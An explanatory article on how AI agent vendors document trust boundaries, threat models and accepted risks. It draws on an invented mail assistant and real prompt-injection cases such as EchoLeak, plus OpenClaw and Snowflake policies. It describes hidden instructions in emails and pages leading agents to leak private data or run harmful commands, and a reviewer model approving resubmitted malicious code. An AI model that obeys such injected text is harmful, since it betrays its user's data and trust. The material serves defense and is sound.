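# Documenting the Security Contract of AI Products: Trust Boundaries, Threat Models and Accepted Risks

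## What a security contract is and why AI agents need one

A software product's security contract is everything its maker has said publicly about what the product protects, against whom, and which risks the user bears. It need not be a legal contract, and readers usually have to piece it together from documentation, on-screen warnings, the rules of a bug bounty (a program that pays for valid reports of security flaws) and, for AI products, the system card (a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards). Makers of operating systems and browsers were writing down such terms before AI agents became common. Agents are AI systems that act through tools, such as by running commands, browsing or sending mail. Their security contracts are harder to write because an agent's safety depends partly on the behavior of a language model, and that behavior sometimes fails.

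The running example is an invented mail assistant that reads a user's inbox, browses the web and can send mail. A stranger sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant, hidden so that the user won't notice them. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email along with the others, follows the hidden instructions, and forwards a private bank statement to an address the stranger controls. The summary it gives the user looks ordinary.

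The vendor could call the leak of the bank statement from the user's inbox a bug, a known limit of the product, or the user's own fault. The event alone doesn't settle which it is, so the answer depends on what the vendor had written beforehand. If the vendor had written that no incoming message can cause the assistant to send mail, the leak is a bug. If it had written that hidden instructions may sometimes mislead the assistant, and that people who handle sensitive mail should keep the confirmation step on, the leak looks more like a known limit, and a user who switched the step off will get some of the blame.

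A real product has had a very similar flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the firm Aim Security found that one hostile email could make Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, send private data to an attacker. The user did not have to open the message, only to ask Copilot about a subject it mentioned. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and published a CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, stresses that the attacker needed no account on the victim's system.

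Microsoft's answer, then, was "bug", and *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* gives the rule behind it. A hidden instruction is a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as an action the user did not intend or data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place an attacker can read. An instruction that merely influences the model's output is not necessarily a vulnerability.

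The patch closed only one route. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively named ReLeak. Criminals have also adopted the idea. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

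### The parts of a contract

A usable contract has six parts. The right-hand column gives a sample line for the mail assistant.

| Part | What the vendor states | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Protected assets | The data and powers the product guards | The contents of the mailbox, and the power to send mail in the user's name |
| Trusted parties | Whose commands the product acts on | The user and the vendor |
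| Trust boundaries | Lines that data or commands from a less trusted party should not cross without a check | Between any received message and the send function |
| Attackers considered | Whom the design is meant to withstand | Anyone who can email the user or publish a web page, but not someone who already has the user's password |
| Accepted risks | Risks the vendor knows of and has decided to leave in the product | A hostile email may distort a summary |
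| User's duties | What the user must do for the rest to hold | Check the recipient and the text before approving a message |

Under these terms, the leak is a bug because a stranger's command reached the send function without a check. If the contract also listed the accepted risk "with automatic sending switched on, a hostile email may cause the assistant to send mail", the same leak would be a risk the vendor had already disclosed to users who chose that setting. A threat model states which assets a design protects, which attackers and attacks it defends against, and what it leaves undefended. The security contract adds what this means for users.

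An accepted risk differs from a known issue, which is a defect the vendor has acknowledged and says it will fix. Someone deciding whether to connect a work mailbox to an agent needs to know which one a warning describes, because only a known issue gives them a reason to wait for the next version.

### How prompt injection works

The attack on the mail assistant is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or email. It works because the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all enter the language model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) gives the standard account, which is that the sources deserve different levels of trust, but the same layers of the network process all of them, and the architecture has no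 hard boundary between instructions and data.

Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly built site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer its instructions or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with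 privileges that someone without them can talk into using them on their behalf.

Developers label the text a model receives to show which passages come from the user and which come from a tool. Web pages and emails that an agent fetches are usually labeled as tool output. To find out what the labels achieve, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical passages that differed only in their label, so the probes could learn only the label's effect. Then they took text that real users had written and labeled it as tool output. Despite that label, the probes put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent on average across four models, and that of "tool" never above 20 percent, which means the models classified the text by how it sounded.

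The same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the hidden command registered least as user text and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may differ for the largest commercial models.

Better recognition of sources may not be enough, either. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal state can carry a readable signal that distinguishes instructions from data without that signal offering a dependable way to change the model's next action. The paper's interventions reduced successful attacks at some positions in the text but transferred poorly from one channel to another.

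*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, labels and warnings in the prompt as useful engineering, but says they don't create a hard security boundary. In a post about its own browser agent, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared the problem to the online scams that target people, and thought a complete solution unlikely.

The Decoder objected that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agent. The objection seems right for the mail assistant, whose user never saw the hostile passage and so could not guard against it. A duty that users cannot perform protects nobody, and a contract that relies on one has accepted a risk without saying so.

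Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking are related attacks that need separate treatment. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types in the hostile text. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to ignore its own safety rules. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking. By Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. However, Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogs of AI threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

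A security contract needs to distinguish attacks by the user from attacks on the user. A user who jailbreaks the mail assistant into writing something offensive has broken the vendor's content rules, while a stranger who injects instructions through an email has stolen from the user. A vendor that promises only "protection against prompt injection" has not said which of these it means.

### Precedents in Windows, Chromium and Node.js

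Microsoft published a draft of its rules for Windows flaws in June 2018. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), Microsoft would check whether each reported flaw violated a "promise" made by a security boundary or feature that the company had committed to defending. The final version followed in September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted to be transparent, so that researchers and customers would know in advance which kinds of flaw it intends to fix.

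The current *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* uses "goal or intent" where the draft had "promise", but the test is much the same. Microsoft asks whether a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft normally releases a security update. Otherwise, it leaves the flaw for a future version, if it addresses it at all. Microsoft lists ten boundaries, each with a goal, such as preventing an ordinary program from tampering with the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also lists things that people mistake for boundaries, and adds that nothing counts as a boundary unless it is listed as one.

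Defense-in-depth features rank below boundaries. They make attacks harder but are not guaranteed to stop them. One example is User Account Control, the window that asks for consent before a program changes the system. Many users presumably think it is a security boundary, but Microsoft states in its table that it does not intend to issue security updates for ways around it. Microsoft reasons that an attacker who gets past such a feature still needs a flaw in a real boundary, or some other trick, to do damage.

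A researcher can therefore predict how Microsoft will respond to a report before writing it. They can expect an update if the flaw is severe enough and lets an ordinary account reach the kernel, but not if it requires an administrator's account, because administrators already control the machine. The prediction may be wrong, since Microsoft reserves the right to depart from its criteria in either direction.

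Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, explains its exclusions at more length. Someone who has logged into a computer as its owner can alter the browser's files and read all the owner's data. The *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes such attacks from its threat model on the grounds that no application could defend against them, then lists measures that do help, such as disk encryption, separate accounts and a screen lock.

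The same FAQ now covers Chrome's AI features, and its entries include all three answers the mail assistant's vendor had to choose from. If hidden instructions in a web page cause unintended actions or leak information, that may be a security issue, and the developers want a report. Guardrails on what the AI writes "do not form a security boundary", and failing to strip invisible text from a page is not a vulnerability, because nobody can do so in every case. Attacks that require users to paste in a malicious prompt from a website also fall outside the boundary, because Chrome's AI features treat what the user enters as trusted. Under these rules, the hostile passage reaching the mail assistant's model would be a known limit, while the forwarded bank statement could qualify as a bug.

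Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, defines its security contract by what it does and does not trust. Its *Security* policy lists what the software does not trust, chiefly data arriving over network connections, and states that it trusts everything else, including the operating system and any code it is asked to run. A developer who installs a malicious add-on can thus predict that the project will not treat the result as a flaw in Node.js. A companion guide covers such threats, which application developers have to handle themselves.

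Under the policy, whether something counts as a vulnerability can depend on documentation alone. If Node.js loads a configuration file by default and the documentation does not mention it, that is a vulnerability, but if the documentation does mention it, an attack that depends on changing the file is not. The maintainers accept that the fix for the undocumented case may be to edit the documentation. This is reasonable for programmers, who can respond to the new sentence by locking down the file. It would be a poor fix for the mail assistant, because a new line in a help page would turn the leak from a bug into documented behavior without preventing a stranger's email from causing it again.

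### Limits in code and limits in the model

The Windows, Chromium and Node.js contracts mostly concern limits that ordinary code enforces. An agent has such limits too, but some of its limits depend only on the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. Microsoft's article on prompt injection calls the two kinds of defense deterministic and probabilistic. A deterministic defense guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does, while a probabilistic one makes the attack less likely to succeed.

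Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, explains that Claude Code enforces permission rules and the model does not. Written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A rule that blocks a command by matching its text will still miss the same command written another way. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and directs users who need a firm limit to a sandbox, which restricts file and network access however the agent phrases its commands. According to a lecture at UT Austin, the operating system enforces limits of this kind, so they don't depend on good intentions.

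Some checks look like firm limits but depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode by default. The reviewer may well catch things that a tired person would approve, but a security contract should still describe it as a model whose judgment can be wrong.

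It matters whether code or a model's training enforces a limit. Suppose a model resists a certain sort of hidden instruction 99 times in 100. If an attacker sends 100 emails containing such an instruction, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A vendor can usually find and repair a faulty line of code, after which the same attack stops working, whereas further training of a model lowers the rate at which attacks succeed. Each failure can also do more harm than before. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security researcher Ariel Fogel's point that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

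When the mail assistant's vendor writes "the assistant will not forward private mail to strangers", this could mean that the vendor has told the model not to do it, or that the code that sends mail refuses any address the user has not approved, whatever the model has read. An instruction to the model should have the status Microsoft gives User Account Control, which is helpful but is not a guarantee. A check in the sending code can support a guarantee, but only for mail, because an assistant that also browses the web might leak the same information that way.

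A mixed design is only as strong as its weaker part. Microsoft applies this rule in the Windows criteria, where a defense-in-depth feature doesn't meet the bar for servicing if it depends on something that doesn't meet it. If the mail assistant's code asks for the user's approval only when the model has judged a message to be sensitive, the approval step is only as reliable as the model's judgment. A hostile email that can mislead the model about what to send can also mislead it about what is sensitive.

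## Drawing the trust boundaries

To draw the trust boundaries, a vendor has to find every route by which an outsider's words could set off a damaging action. The work has four steps:

1. List every source of text the agent reads and every action it can take.
2. Name who controls each of them.
3. Mark where text from a less trusted party can reach a powerful action.
4. Write down what stops it there, and whether code or the model enforces the stop.

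The mail assistant receives text from the vendor's instructions, the user's requests, incoming mail, web pages and anything it saved in earlier sessions. It can read mail, open web addresses, send mail, save preferences and write answers to the user. Lists of text sources tend to omit text that people don't think of as content. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and command through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. In four cases, hostile instructions could reach the model through such text: a Slack channel's metadata, log headers, a link's name and part of a file path. The mail assistant's list of sources therefore needs to include sender names, subject lines and attachment file names.

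The list should also cover data flows in both directions. The data flow table in OpenClaw's draft threat model (2026) has a row for the agent's requests to websites but none for the pages that come back, which can carry indirect prompt injections. A diagram in the same document does show the returned pages.

Naming who controls a source means identifying who could have written its text, who may not be the person who delivered it. For example, a colleague's reply may quote a stranger's email in full. OpenClaw's documentation distinguishes who can trigger the agent from what the model can see. An allowlist of approved senders determines who can trigger the agent, but by default the model still sees quoted replies and thread history from people who aren't on the list. Similarly, the mail assistant takes instructions only from its user, but anyone with an email account can send text that it reads.

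Willison's "lethal trifecta" makes the third step quicker. An agent is especially at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies this to an email agent much like the one here and suggests removing or narrowing one of the three. The agent could process only mail from trusted senders, reach only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Restricting recipients would be less disruptive than restricting senders, which would make the assistant useless to anyone whose job involves email from strangers.

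For the fourth step, it helps to assume that the attacker completely controls the model and ask whether the stop still holds. If it does, code enforces it; otherwise, the vendor is relying on the model's good behavior. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends designing on much the same assumption.

Code can enforce fairly fine distinctions. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. A rule can then forbid sending a bank statement to an address that came from a stranger's email.

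### A boundary table for the mail assistant

| Less trusted source | What it could reach | What stops it | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received mail, including names and attachments | Sending mail | The send function holds each message until the user approves the full address and the text | Code, then the user's judgment |
| Received mail | Opening a web address that carries private data out | The browser opens only addresses the user typed or that a public index already contains | Code |
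| Web pages | Reading the mailbox | Browsing runs in a separate session with no access to mail or to the user's logins | Code |
| Received mail and web pages | The answer the user reads | The vendor trained the model to ignore instructions in content | The model |
| Received mail and web pages | Saved rules, such as "forward all invoices" | Only the settings screen can create a rule | Code |
| Another user of a shared mailbox | This user's conversations with the assistant | The server checks the account behind every request | Code |

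The second row is there because a web address can contain data, so opening it may send that data to whoever runs the site. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already restrict automatic fetching to publicly indexed addresses for this reason. The third row leaves some risk because the browsing session must eventually return something to the main assistant, and a hostile page may have influenced what it returns. The vendor should treat whatever comes back as untrusted text, subject to the other rows.

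Filling in the first row with "the model ignores instructions in email" would treat the model's caution as enforcement. OpenClaw's draft threat model makes this error. It draws five trust boundaries, one of them around external content such as fetched pages and emails, where the only protections listed are tags around the content and a security notice to the model. Both work only if the model heeds them, and in the same document OpenClaw rates the remaining risk of indirect injection as high because the model may ignore the wrapper.

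The last row is there to prevent readers from mistaking a label for access control. Software often labels each conversation so that new messages join the right history, but the label doesn't establish who sent them. If the mail assistant's server released a conversation to anyone who supplied its label, two colleagues sharing a support mailbox could read each other's questions. The draft threat model contains the same mistake. It draws "session isolation" as a boundary and lists the session key, OpenClaw's label for a conversation, as part of it. In the later trust model, OpenClaw calls the key a "routing selector, not an authorization token" and closes reports that assume otherwise.

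### One boundary around each OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that authenticates callers and routes their messages to the agent. The maintainers draw one trust boundary around each gateway and don't promise to protect the people inside it from each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's powers. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or operating-system accounts.

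OpenClaw's maintainers have widened its trust boundary. In May 2026, the documentation described a personal assistant with one trusted operator. By July, it also allowed a team whose members trust each other, and the September version keeps that wording. The change matters because, by default, any agent that runs outside a sandbox and has tools can read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Coworkers who trust each other not to sabotage a server may still not want to share everything they have asked an assistant. The documentation discloses the default and explains how to narrow it, but a team that skips that paragraph will have agreed to share more than it intended.

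The most useful part of the trust model for people who report flaws is a table of controls with a column headed "Common misread", where the maintainers list the wrong conclusion reporters tend to draw from each control. Microsoft's list of things people mistake for Windows boundaries serves the same purpose.

### The wording of the prompt injection exclusion

OpenClaw's policy for security reports excludes prompt injection, but the exclusion has changed. Unofficial mirrors of the project's repository preserve successive copies of the policy. The copies' growing length indicates the order of the changes, but not the exact dates.

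In release 2026.2.22, OpenClaw listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. A longer copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) kept that line and added a list of common false positives, including injection "without a boundary bypass". The two entries conflict if an injected instruction also breaks out of the sandbox, because the first excludes all prompt injection reports, while the second implies that this one might count.

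A later copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) resolved most of the conflict by excluding only prompt injection that bypasses no policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. It also added the reasoning that the model is not a trusted party and that security has to come from other controls. A parenthesis in the list of false positives still described prompt injection as out of scope without qualification. By May, the project's documentation used the narrower wording and did not include the parenthesis.

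Two flaws from spring 2026 show what still counts as a vulnerability under the narrow wording. In April, the maintainers fixed a flaw that let the model change gateway settings reserved for the operator. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) records it as a medium-severity bypass of the guard between model and operator. In May, they fixed another hole in the same guard. According to the database, they rated this one high, giving as a reason that their security model treats the AI model as untrusted. Such an attack can begin with just an injected instruction, but it counts because it also gets past a check in code that should have stopped it. The first fix added to the settings that the model may not change, while the second refuses any change outside a short permitted list, which is safer because a forgotten setting stays locked.

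Under this narrow wording, an attack can only bypass a boundary that is switched on. A later copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* lists the sandbox as off by default and excludes reports that claim only that commands then run directly on the host computer. The documentation adds that, by default, OpenClaw runs such commands without asking for approval, and calls this "intentional UX". On a default installation, a hidden instruction that gets the agent to run a harmful command may therefore bypass no boundary, and the maintainers could close a report of it under their own rules.

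Microsoft's rule, by contrast, depends on what the injection does, whether or not there was a check to get past. If the mail assistant sent mail without any approval step, the theft of the bank statement would be a bug under Microsoft's rule, but OpenClaw would probably close the report under its own. A vendor that adopts OpenClaw's rule should publish its default settings next to the exclusion, because the defaults determine how much the exclusion covers.

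### Whether the trust page contradicted the policy

OpenClaw's trust page uses the sentence "Nothing is out of scope" to introduce a list of the components its security program covers, from the mobile apps to the add-on marketplace. The policy's long list of exclusions applies to kinds of report. The two are compatible because a project can review all of its code and still decline to treat every complaint about that code as a vulnerability.

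Still, the sentence was likely to mislead. The policy sends reporters to the trust page for full instructions, but that page does not mention the exclusions and places third-party plugins in scope. A later revision of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* treats an installed plugin as trusted code, so a report that a plugin misbehaved after installation would not be accepted without proof that the plugin had bypassed a boundary.

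The trust page and the documentation contradicted each other about the default for commands. In May 2026, OpenClaw stated on the trust page that it denied commands outside the allowlist by default and asked the user for approval. In the documentation stored the same month, the default was to run commands on the host without approval. Someone who relied on the trust page would have entered, in the fourth step of the procedure, a stop that their installation did not have. That mistake could do far more harm than imprecise wording about scope.

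### Where OpenClaw's boundaries failed

Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the system that failed and compared them with the 190 in a February snapshot.

| Where the flaw lay | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
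| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handoff from the model's decision to a tool | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these are failures of ordinary code. The small share involving text the model reads does not show that prompt injection is rare, because the maintainers close reports of injection alone without action, which presumably discourages people from filing them. The table does show that calling a boundary code-enforced is not enough, because the code must also be correct.

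Thirteen advisories about incoming messages describe the same mistake, in which OpenClaw checked a sender against the allowlist using a name that the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could pass the check by changing their display name to match an approved one. Telegram usernames are unique, but their owners can give them up, and the next person to claim the name inherits the access. The Telegram code included an automated test confirming that approval by username worked. The programmers who fixed the flaw renamed the test and reversed its expected result.

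Each platform already assigned its users a permanent identifier, but the programmers who connected OpenClaw to the platforms worked separately, and each used the readable name instead. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. The same choice arises in how the mail assistant stores approved recipients. If it stores "Anna from accounting" instead of Anna's full address, a stranger can use that name to pass as her.

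The rules on commands failed because OpenClaw tried to recognize a command from its text, a weakness Anthropic also warns of in Claude Code's rules. OpenClaw left the sandbox's isolation to the underlying container software, so the strength of the sandbox depended on how someone had configured that software.

Some attacks crossed several boundaries in turn. Three flaws, each rated moderate or high, together let a tool call by the model run code on the host without a login. Related flaws let a tool call direct the gateway's connection, along with its access token, to an address the attacker chose. Each layer made its own trust decisions, so fixing one did not show whether flaws in the others could still be combined. A boundary table helps here if someone reads down it as well as across, asking what an attacker who had crossed one boundary could do at the next.

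One attack avoided the command checks. Someone published a skill, which is a downloadable set of instructions for the agent, that posed as a finance tool and contained a notice that users had to install an extra program first. The agent could pass this notice on to its user, and a user who followed it would install malware themselves. The mail assistant has a similar weakness in the fourth row of its table, where only the model's training protects the answer the user reads. A summary that gives a false phone number for the user's bank may cost the user money even if the assistant sends no mail and opens no web address.

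### Snowflake's table for CoCo Desktop

CoCo Desktop, a coding application from the data company Snowflake, has an agent that can run commands, edit files and query databases. Snowflake's security overview lists five boundaries, what each one controls and where users set it. The table below condenses that list and adds, for each boundary, a gap that Snowflake discloses elsewhere on the same page. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

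| Boundary | What it gates | Where it lives | A disclosed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Whether the agent runs in a folder at all | A trust dialog | After the user trusts the folder, most configuration files reload silently when they change |
| Permission mode | Whether the agent asks before using tools, editing files or running queries | The chat input | One setting approves every tool call automatically |
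| Plugins, skills and MCP servers | Whether a source is active | A single consent when the user adds it | Sources carry no cryptographic signature, and changed skills do not prompt again |
| Network domains | Whether the agent can reach an address | Approval for each address | Fetched text enters the model's main context instead of an isolated one |
| Snowflake credentials | Where login material sits and which processes can read it | The operating system's credential store | Authorization headers for MCP servers sit in a configuration file as plain text |

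This format suits administrators configuring the product, who can go down the rows and find the setting for each one. OpenClaw's table mainly helps someone decide whether to file a report. A vendor could publish both, since users and researchers have different questions.

The last column shows why a list of boundaries should include the exceptions to each one. A user who trusts a folder also trusts most of what other people later put in its configuration files. In a summary for IT departments, Snowflake writes that authentication tokens are never stored in plaintext configuration, which is hard to reconcile with the disclosure about authorization headers. The optional sandbox's name could also mislead readers, because the sandbox restricts only terminal commands, not file edits, database queries or calls to MCP servers.

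Snowflake covers prompt injection in a warning below the table. The agent treats files, fetched web pages and tool output as instructions, and Snowflake calls all of this "user-supplied content". That term only loosely describes a web page the agent fetched itself. Snowflake tells users that defending against injection in this content is "your responsibility", though it also supplies defenses, including approval prompts and scanners for tool output.

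### Which duties users can carry out

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing an agent among several parties. Developers of the underlying model should keep strengthening it against prompt injection and anticipate how others will deploy it. Deployers, who serve the agent to users, should isolate it, give it the fewest permissions it needs, validate its inputs and outputs, and watch for odd behavior. Users choose what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke. The Forum also mentions outside parties such as merchants, whose sites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

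The brief defines tool providers but assigns them no duties. This omission matters because the brief also warns that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions. The mail assistant's vendor is the deployer, and another company may supply the connector to the mailbox. That company could at least offer separate permissions for reading and sending mail. Otherwise, the vendor cannot grant the assistant one without the other.

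The brief gives a sensible test for such divisions: guidance for each party should match the layers that party directly controls. Some of the duties vendors assign to users pass this test. The mail assistant's user can decide whether to connect a work mailbox, and can disconnect it later. Running separate OpenClaw gateways for people who don't trust each other is also feasible, at least for someone comfortable administering a server.

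Snowflake asks users to vet content before the agent reads it. Users with the skill and time can do this for a plugin or a folder of code. It doesn't work for the mail assistant, because a user who had to inspect every message first would have no use for a summary. The vendor controls the send function and the browser, so the vendor should be responsible for containing a hostile email.

Approving outgoing messages is a harder case. The duty looks fair because the user can see the recipient and the text and can stop the message, but the Frontier Model Forum doubts that approvals mean much when people click through them, and warns that some designs may create an "illusion of oversight". If the assistant asks only when a message is going to a new address, a user may see a few prompts a week and read them. If it asks forty times a day, the table should no longer count the user's judgment as a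 safeguard.

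## Writing down the accepted risks

The mail assistant's vendor can't rule out that a hostile email will change the answer the user reads unless the assistant stops summarizing mail from strangers. But the vendor can describe the risk well enough for users to decide whether to accept it. To do that, it has to separate three kinds of statement that companies often publish under one heading.

The entry for a known issue needs a target date for the fix and a workaround. If the approval window cut off very long addresses, the vendor would list that as a known issue. An accepted risk involves an attacker the product is meant to withstand but who the vendor expects will sometimes succeed. The distorted summary is an accepted risk because the contract's list of attackers includes anyone who can email the user. Attacks outside the threat model are those the vendor never set out to resist, such as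 one by someone who already has the user's password.

Waiting for a fix helps users only with a known issue. They have to decide whether they can tolerate an accepted risk, given what is in their mailbox. For an attack outside the threat model, they need other protection, such as a second login factor.

Mislabeling therefore causes problems. If the vendor calls the distorted summary a known issue, a cautious company may put off connecting its mailboxes to wait for a fix that isn't coming. If the vendor calls the cut-off address an accepted risk, its staff are under little pressure to fix a simple bug. If it puts hostile email outside the threat model, it excludes the main attacker of a product that exists to read email.

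When the label is in doubt, it helps to ask what the vendor would do if it had a working fix. For a known issue, it would ship the fix. For an accepted risk, it would first weigh the expense or loss of features. For an attack outside the threat model, there may be nothing in the product to repair. Labels can also go out of date. If the vendor has postponed the target date for fixing a known issue three times, it is in effect accepting the risk and should relabel the issue.

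### The fields of an entry

The table below sets out the fields and fills them in for the distorted summary. The figures are as invented as the product.

| Field | What the vendor writes | Entry for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who can attempt it, and with what access | Anyone who can email the user or publish a page the assistant reads |
| Precondition | What must happen first, and under which settings | The assistant reads the hostile text while answering a question. Default settings are enough |
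| Worst effect | The most harm it can do, and where the harm stops | The answer gives a criminal's phone number as the bank's, and the user loses money by calling it. The assistant still cannot send mail without approval |
| Measured rate | Successes, attempts, type of attacker, version and date | Of 1,200 hostile emails tried once each, 12 changed the answer (1%). Testers who could revise an email up to 20 times succeeded in 45 of 150 scenarios (30%). Version 4.2, November 2026 |
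| Existing safeguards | Each safeguard, and whether code or the model enforces it | Training to ignore instructions in mail (the model). A list beside each answer of the messages the assistant read (code) |
| What the user can do | Steps an ordinary user can carry out | Take phone numbers and payment details from the bank's own card or website. Turn off summaries of mail from unknown senders |
| Owner | Someone with the power to change the product | The head of the mail product |
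| Review date | A date, and the events that bring it forward | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model |

The worst-effect field should describe what a competent attacker would do with the flaw. Vendors will be tempted to write something milder, such as "Summaries may contain inaccuracies." That is true of the mail assistant, but readers would take it to mean accidental errors, not a thief choosing the phone number. If code limits the harm, the field should also state that limit, because it lets users compare products.

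The best advice to users works even if they never notice the attack. Willison (2025) suggests that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them. Similarly, calling a bank on the number printed on the back of a card protects customers who don't recognize a scam. Telling users to "watch for suspicious behavior" is less useful because they have to detect something the attacker has hidden.

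Each entry has an owner because someone decided to accept the risk, and a review date because the reasons for that decision may stop applying. A new model may be easier or harder to mislead, and a new feature can make a harmless effect harmful. For example, if the assistant gains the ability to place phone calls, it could call a false number that appears in a summary. Dating each entry and keeping earlier versions also helps to establish later what the vendor knew, which may matter if someone sues.

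### From a rate to a cumulative risk

A success rate of 1 percent is the chance that one hostile email works, but a user wants to know whether any of them will. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

This calculation gives the earlier figure of 63 percent for 100 emails at 1 percent each. At the same rate, the probability is 9.6 percent for 10 attempts and more than 99 percent for 500. To keep it at 1 percent over 1,000 attempts, the vendor would need a p of about one in 100,000.

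The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent. Real attacks violate both conditions, which causes errors in opposite directions.

The formula overstates the risk to a single target when attempts are correlated. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after 8 attempts, and a success within 200 would have been almost certain. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. With Anthropic's additional safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent, which is still high for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

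The formula underestimates the risk from an adaptive attacker, who raises p over time by studying each failure. In the mail assistant's entry, 20 independent attempts at 1 percent would succeed at least once about 18 percent of the time. The testers reached 30 percent because they could revise the email.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without learning anything. The Hacker News' *Google Patches Antigravity IDE Flaw* (2026) describes an experiment in which Manifold Security researchers submitted malicious code under a well-known developer's name to an automated reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude. The reviewer flagged it for a person to check. When the researchers closed the submission and opened the same one again, the reviewer approved it.

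For a vendor with many users, the expected number of victims is often a more useful figure. If an attacker sends one email to a million users and each copy has a 1 percent chance of working, the expected number is 10,000, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes were independent, the actual count would be close to 10,000. But every copy of the assistant runs the same model, so a given email might fail almost everywhere or succeed against a large share of users at once. The vendor should plan for such a large-scale compromise as well as for the average.

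These are reasons to publish measured attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, instead of one rate that readers must extrapolate from. The single-attempt rate is also useful in bounty programs, where a vendor may require that an attack work often enough to reproduce.

### Injection rates in system cards

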